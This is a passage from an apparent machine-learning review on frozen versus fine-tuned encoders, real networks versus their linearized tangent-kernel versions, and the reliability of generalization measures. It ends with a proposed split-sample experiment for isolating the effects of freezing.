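Results also depend on which layer supplies the features. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fitted linear heads at every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million weights, before and after fine-tuning. The final layer worked well on data close to the pretraining data, such as flowers, where the fine-tuned model reached 99.2%. Intermediate layers worked better on images with speckle noise, where the fine-tuned model reached 89.6%. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that under such shifts the best features come from inside the intermediate feedforward blocks. A comparison that takes frozen features only from the last layer can therefore underestimate the encoder. However, these heads were fitted on the shifted data, whereas Kumar and colleagues fitted theirs on familiar data and used shifted data only for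 testing.

*AdapterTune* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with an intermediate method that freezes the pretrained weights of a vision transformer and trains small added modules. Full fine-tuning was better in only 4 of 15 settings, all with small models on house numbers or food. With a larger model, the added modules beat it by 6.5 points on the same food data. On flowers, the added modules scored 97.8% and full fine-tuning 95.7%. But *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* reports 99.2% on flowers for a vision transformer of the same size class, well above both scores. Differences in pretraining or in the fine-tuning recipe can evidently matter more than the choice between the two methods.

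Loss of robustness also remains a problem. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes it as a frequent result of fine-tuning CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, and proposes penalizing changes in the function the network computes.

For language models, the evidence is less direct:

- *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) compared two tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Tuning on a task's own labelled data improved accuracy by 4.5% on emotions and 1.6% on toxic comments, relative to tuning on general text. Neither version was the original frozen model.
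- *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared classifiers for unsafe prompts with an 8-billion-weight model that received only instructions. A fully fine-tuned encoder led by 7.8 points on familiar data. On one shifted collection, every trained classifier was 8 to 23 points behind. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' pattern, but the untrained model was about twenty times larger, came from another family and may have seen the test data in pretraining.
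- *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted classifiers on the frozen features of Qwen3-1.7B to grade answers to mathematics problems, then tested them on other mathematics data sets. With five grades, F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) were only 10% to 28%. With two grades, they were 24% to 63%. Freezing the encoder clearly does not make a head robust by itself.

### Real networks and their linearized versions

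Comparisons with linearized networks hold the architecture fixed and remove feature learning. Chizat and colleagues' linearized image networks did much worse than the originals, but had not fitted their training data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how fast test error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. They trained a small convolutional network to tell synthetic images of dogs from horses, and trained its linearized versions with the same optimizer and settings. For each network, the test error was roughly proportional to n^(−β), where a larger β means faster improvement.

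| Model | β | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized at the initial weights | 0.185 | 42-fold |
| Infinitely wide network, lazy regime | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Real network | 0.307 | 10-fold |

The difference persisted when they changed the optimizer. β was 0.333 with a learning rate three times as high and 0.262 with one a tenth as high. It was 0.276 for networks a quarter as wide and 0.279 for networks sixteen times as wide. At a fixed sample size, however, very wide networks did worse than moderately wide ones and approached the error of the infinitely wide model, as lazy-regime theory predicts.

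Vyas and colleagues then used features from trained networks. They trained the network on m examples, computed its tangent kernel at the final weights, and used that kernel to fit a linear model on n examples. With m = n, the linear model was about as accurate as the network. With m fixed at 16,000 or 64,000, the scaling exponent β fell to about 0.10. Training on 64,000 examples gave better features than training on 16,000, but with both sets the error fell more slowly as n grew than it did for the network itself, so the features must keep improving with more data to match the network's rate.

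For the first half pass through the data, the network and its linearized version behaved alike. After that, the kernel improved at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale, with no sign of leveling off early.

These experiments used two-class tasks and fairly small networks. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on three other tasks. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its tangent kernel had similar errors up to about 10,000 examples. On two synthetic tasks, the network began to outperform the kernel at about 1,000 examples, and its error became orders of magnitude smaller. One of these tasks used multi-index targets, and the other used staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term builds on the one before.

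A model that uses a network's initial features can predict the network's error on some tasks when data are scarce, but not how fast the error falls as data are added. A model that uses the final features reproduces the error at the sample size used to train them, but it needs new features from the network at every other sample size, so it does not predict the rate of decline either. Fixed features are more useful for comparing tasks. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that the real network tends to learn a target function more easily when the function aligns better with the initial tangent kernel.

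The amount of feature learning does not predict the error. Göring, London and colleagues measured how much the tangent kernel changed during training on true and on shuffled labels. On CIFAR-10, it changed by similar amounts for both. On the staircase task the amounts differed, but the difference disappeared when they rescaled the network's output, although the test error hardly changed. Conversely, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Scaling Curves* that networks whose errors fall at similar rates can have kernels that behave in opposite ways. A learning curve alone is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the encoder.

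### Do complexity measures track generalization?

Even a vacuous bound could be informative if its complexity measure were lower for networks that generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rate, with three values each, for a total of 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. They aimed to train all of them to the same low loss. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger generalization gap. Their score for a measure is the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

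| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 |
| True gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 |

The path norm adds up the squared products of weights along all paths from input to output. Sharpness measures how sensitive the training loss is to changes in the weights. A score of −0.537 means the spectral bound put about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order.

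A measure can have a positive score without explaining the generalization gap, because a setting can affect the measure and the gap separately. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a measure that depends only on the network's depth and is otherwise random. It would score 0.362, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore also compared networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure then falls to 0.11, while the path norm scores 0.311 and sharpness rises to 0.516.

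Averaging a measure's performance across experiments can hide the conditions in which it fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental condition.

Zhang and Louis (2025) go further in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. They changed the training of a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, in ways that barely affected its test error:

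- **Optimizer.** With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 for small samples and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not move in one direction.
- **Learning rate.** Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought the path norm back to between 100,000 and a million for small samples. It then fell by four orders of magnitude as the sample grew.
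- **Training time.** After the network had fitted all its training labels, the path norm slowly declined under stochastic gradient descent but kept rising under Adam.

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that different optimizers find different networks, and that a good measure should reflect the difference. The objection has some force here, since two networks can have the same error and still be different functions. It does not apply to another of their tests, which leaves the function exactly the same. Many networks with normalization layers compute the same outputs if all their weights are multiplied by a constant. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates and adjusted weight decay produces the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. If the weights grow by an extra 0.01% per step, after 50,000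 steps they are about 150 times larger than under ordinary training. A measure that depends on their absolute size then changes greatly, although the predictions are the same.

A measure can also be too stable. Zhang and Louis found that a common PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the errors differed widely. They also found that the divergence term in Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds hardly changed with the sample size. The parameter count was the most stable measure, but it had a negative score in Jiang and colleagues' study.

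The measure that did best in their tests is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. It ranked the three data sets correctly and tracked the decline in error as the sample size grew. They calculate it for an infinitely wide network whose features do not adapt, so it cannot reflect any benefit from training the encoder. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend the measure as a reference for testing others.

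Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, offer a partial answer to these negative results. They look only at pairs of networks in which one is lower on both sharpness and complexity, rather than combining the two into one number, and count how often that network has the larger generalization gap. For ResNet-18s without normalization, with the length of the weight vector as the complexity measure, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness as curvature at a point, but in only 3.4% when they measured it with random changes about half as large as the weights.

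Pooling different architectures, optimizers or data sets made the length of the weight vector much less reliable. The size of the network's outputs worked better. For one version of large-scale sharpness, it gave contradictions in 2% to 7% of pairs, compared with 9% to 31% for the length of the weight vector. No combination worked well for wide residual networks without normalization.

One reason for caution is that Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, not in error rate. Doubling all the outputs of a two-class network changes no predictions, but if the network misclassifies an example by a score difference of 5, the loss on that example rises from about 5 to about 10. Larger outputs can therefore widen the gap in loss without changing the error rate. Their method also leaves out every pair of networks in which one is sharper and the other more complex.

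### Separating the effects of freezing

None of these experiments isolates why a bound for frozen encoders fails when the encoder is trained. Freezing leaves fewer weights to fit, makes a difficult optimization problem easy, and stops the labels from influencing the features. Kumar and colleagues' comparison changes all three at once, so it can show which method is more accurate for a given encoder and test set, but not which difference matters for the bound. The comparisons with linearized networks keep the number of trainable weights the same, but change both the optimization and the features. Studies of complexity measures can refute a proposed explanation more easily than establish one.

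Splitting the labelled sample would help. Suppose 50,000 labelled images in two classes are divided at random into halves A and B, and a pretrained encoder is independent of both. Fine-tuning this encoder and a head together on A gives a second encoder. The experiment has four arms.

| Arm | Encoder | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Pretrained | New head fitted on B |
| Split | Fine-tuned on A | New head fitted on B |
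| Reused | Fine-tuned on A | New head fitted on A |
| Joint | Fine-tuned on A | The head trained with it on A |

The split and reused arms have identical encoders, the same kind of head and the same number of examples for fitting it. They differ only in whether the encoder was also trained on those examples. Apart from chance, a larger generalization gap in the reused arm must therefore come from the encoder's dependence on those examples. Repeating the experiment with A and B swapped would show how large the chance differences are.

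Comparing the frozen and split arms shows how much the encoder gained from the labels in A, because both heads are fitted on fresh data. Comparing the reused and joint arms shows the effect of fitting the head separately. One could study capacity by repeating the experiment with different numbers of trainable encoder layers. Training another encoder on the images in A without their labels would separate the effect of the labels from that of the images.

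With 25,000 examples, the union bound for a two-class head on 512 features at 8 bits per weight limits the gap to 24 points. This guarantee holds in the frozen and split arms. The formula gives the same number in the reused arm, but the proof no longer holds. If the measured gap were 40 points in the reused arm and 5 in the split arm, the bound would have failed because of dependence on the sample.

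The gap in the split arm could be small even with a bad encoder. With the memorising encoder, the head would be wrong about half the time both on B and on new images, so the gap would be close to zero even though the classifier would be useless.

Vyas and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this one. They trained a network on n examples, then fitted a linear model with its final tangent kernel, once on the same n examples and once on n fresh ones. The two models had very similar test errors, which suggests that reusing the data did little harm to accuracy. This agrees with Damian and colleagues' suspicion that their theorem requires extra examples for a reused sample because of the method of proof. But a tangent-kernel model has as many features as the network has weights, so counting its possible heads gives a vacuous bound even on fresh data. Testing the bound requires a much smaller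 head, such as one on the 512 features of the last hidden layer, and a comparison of training errors as well as test errors.
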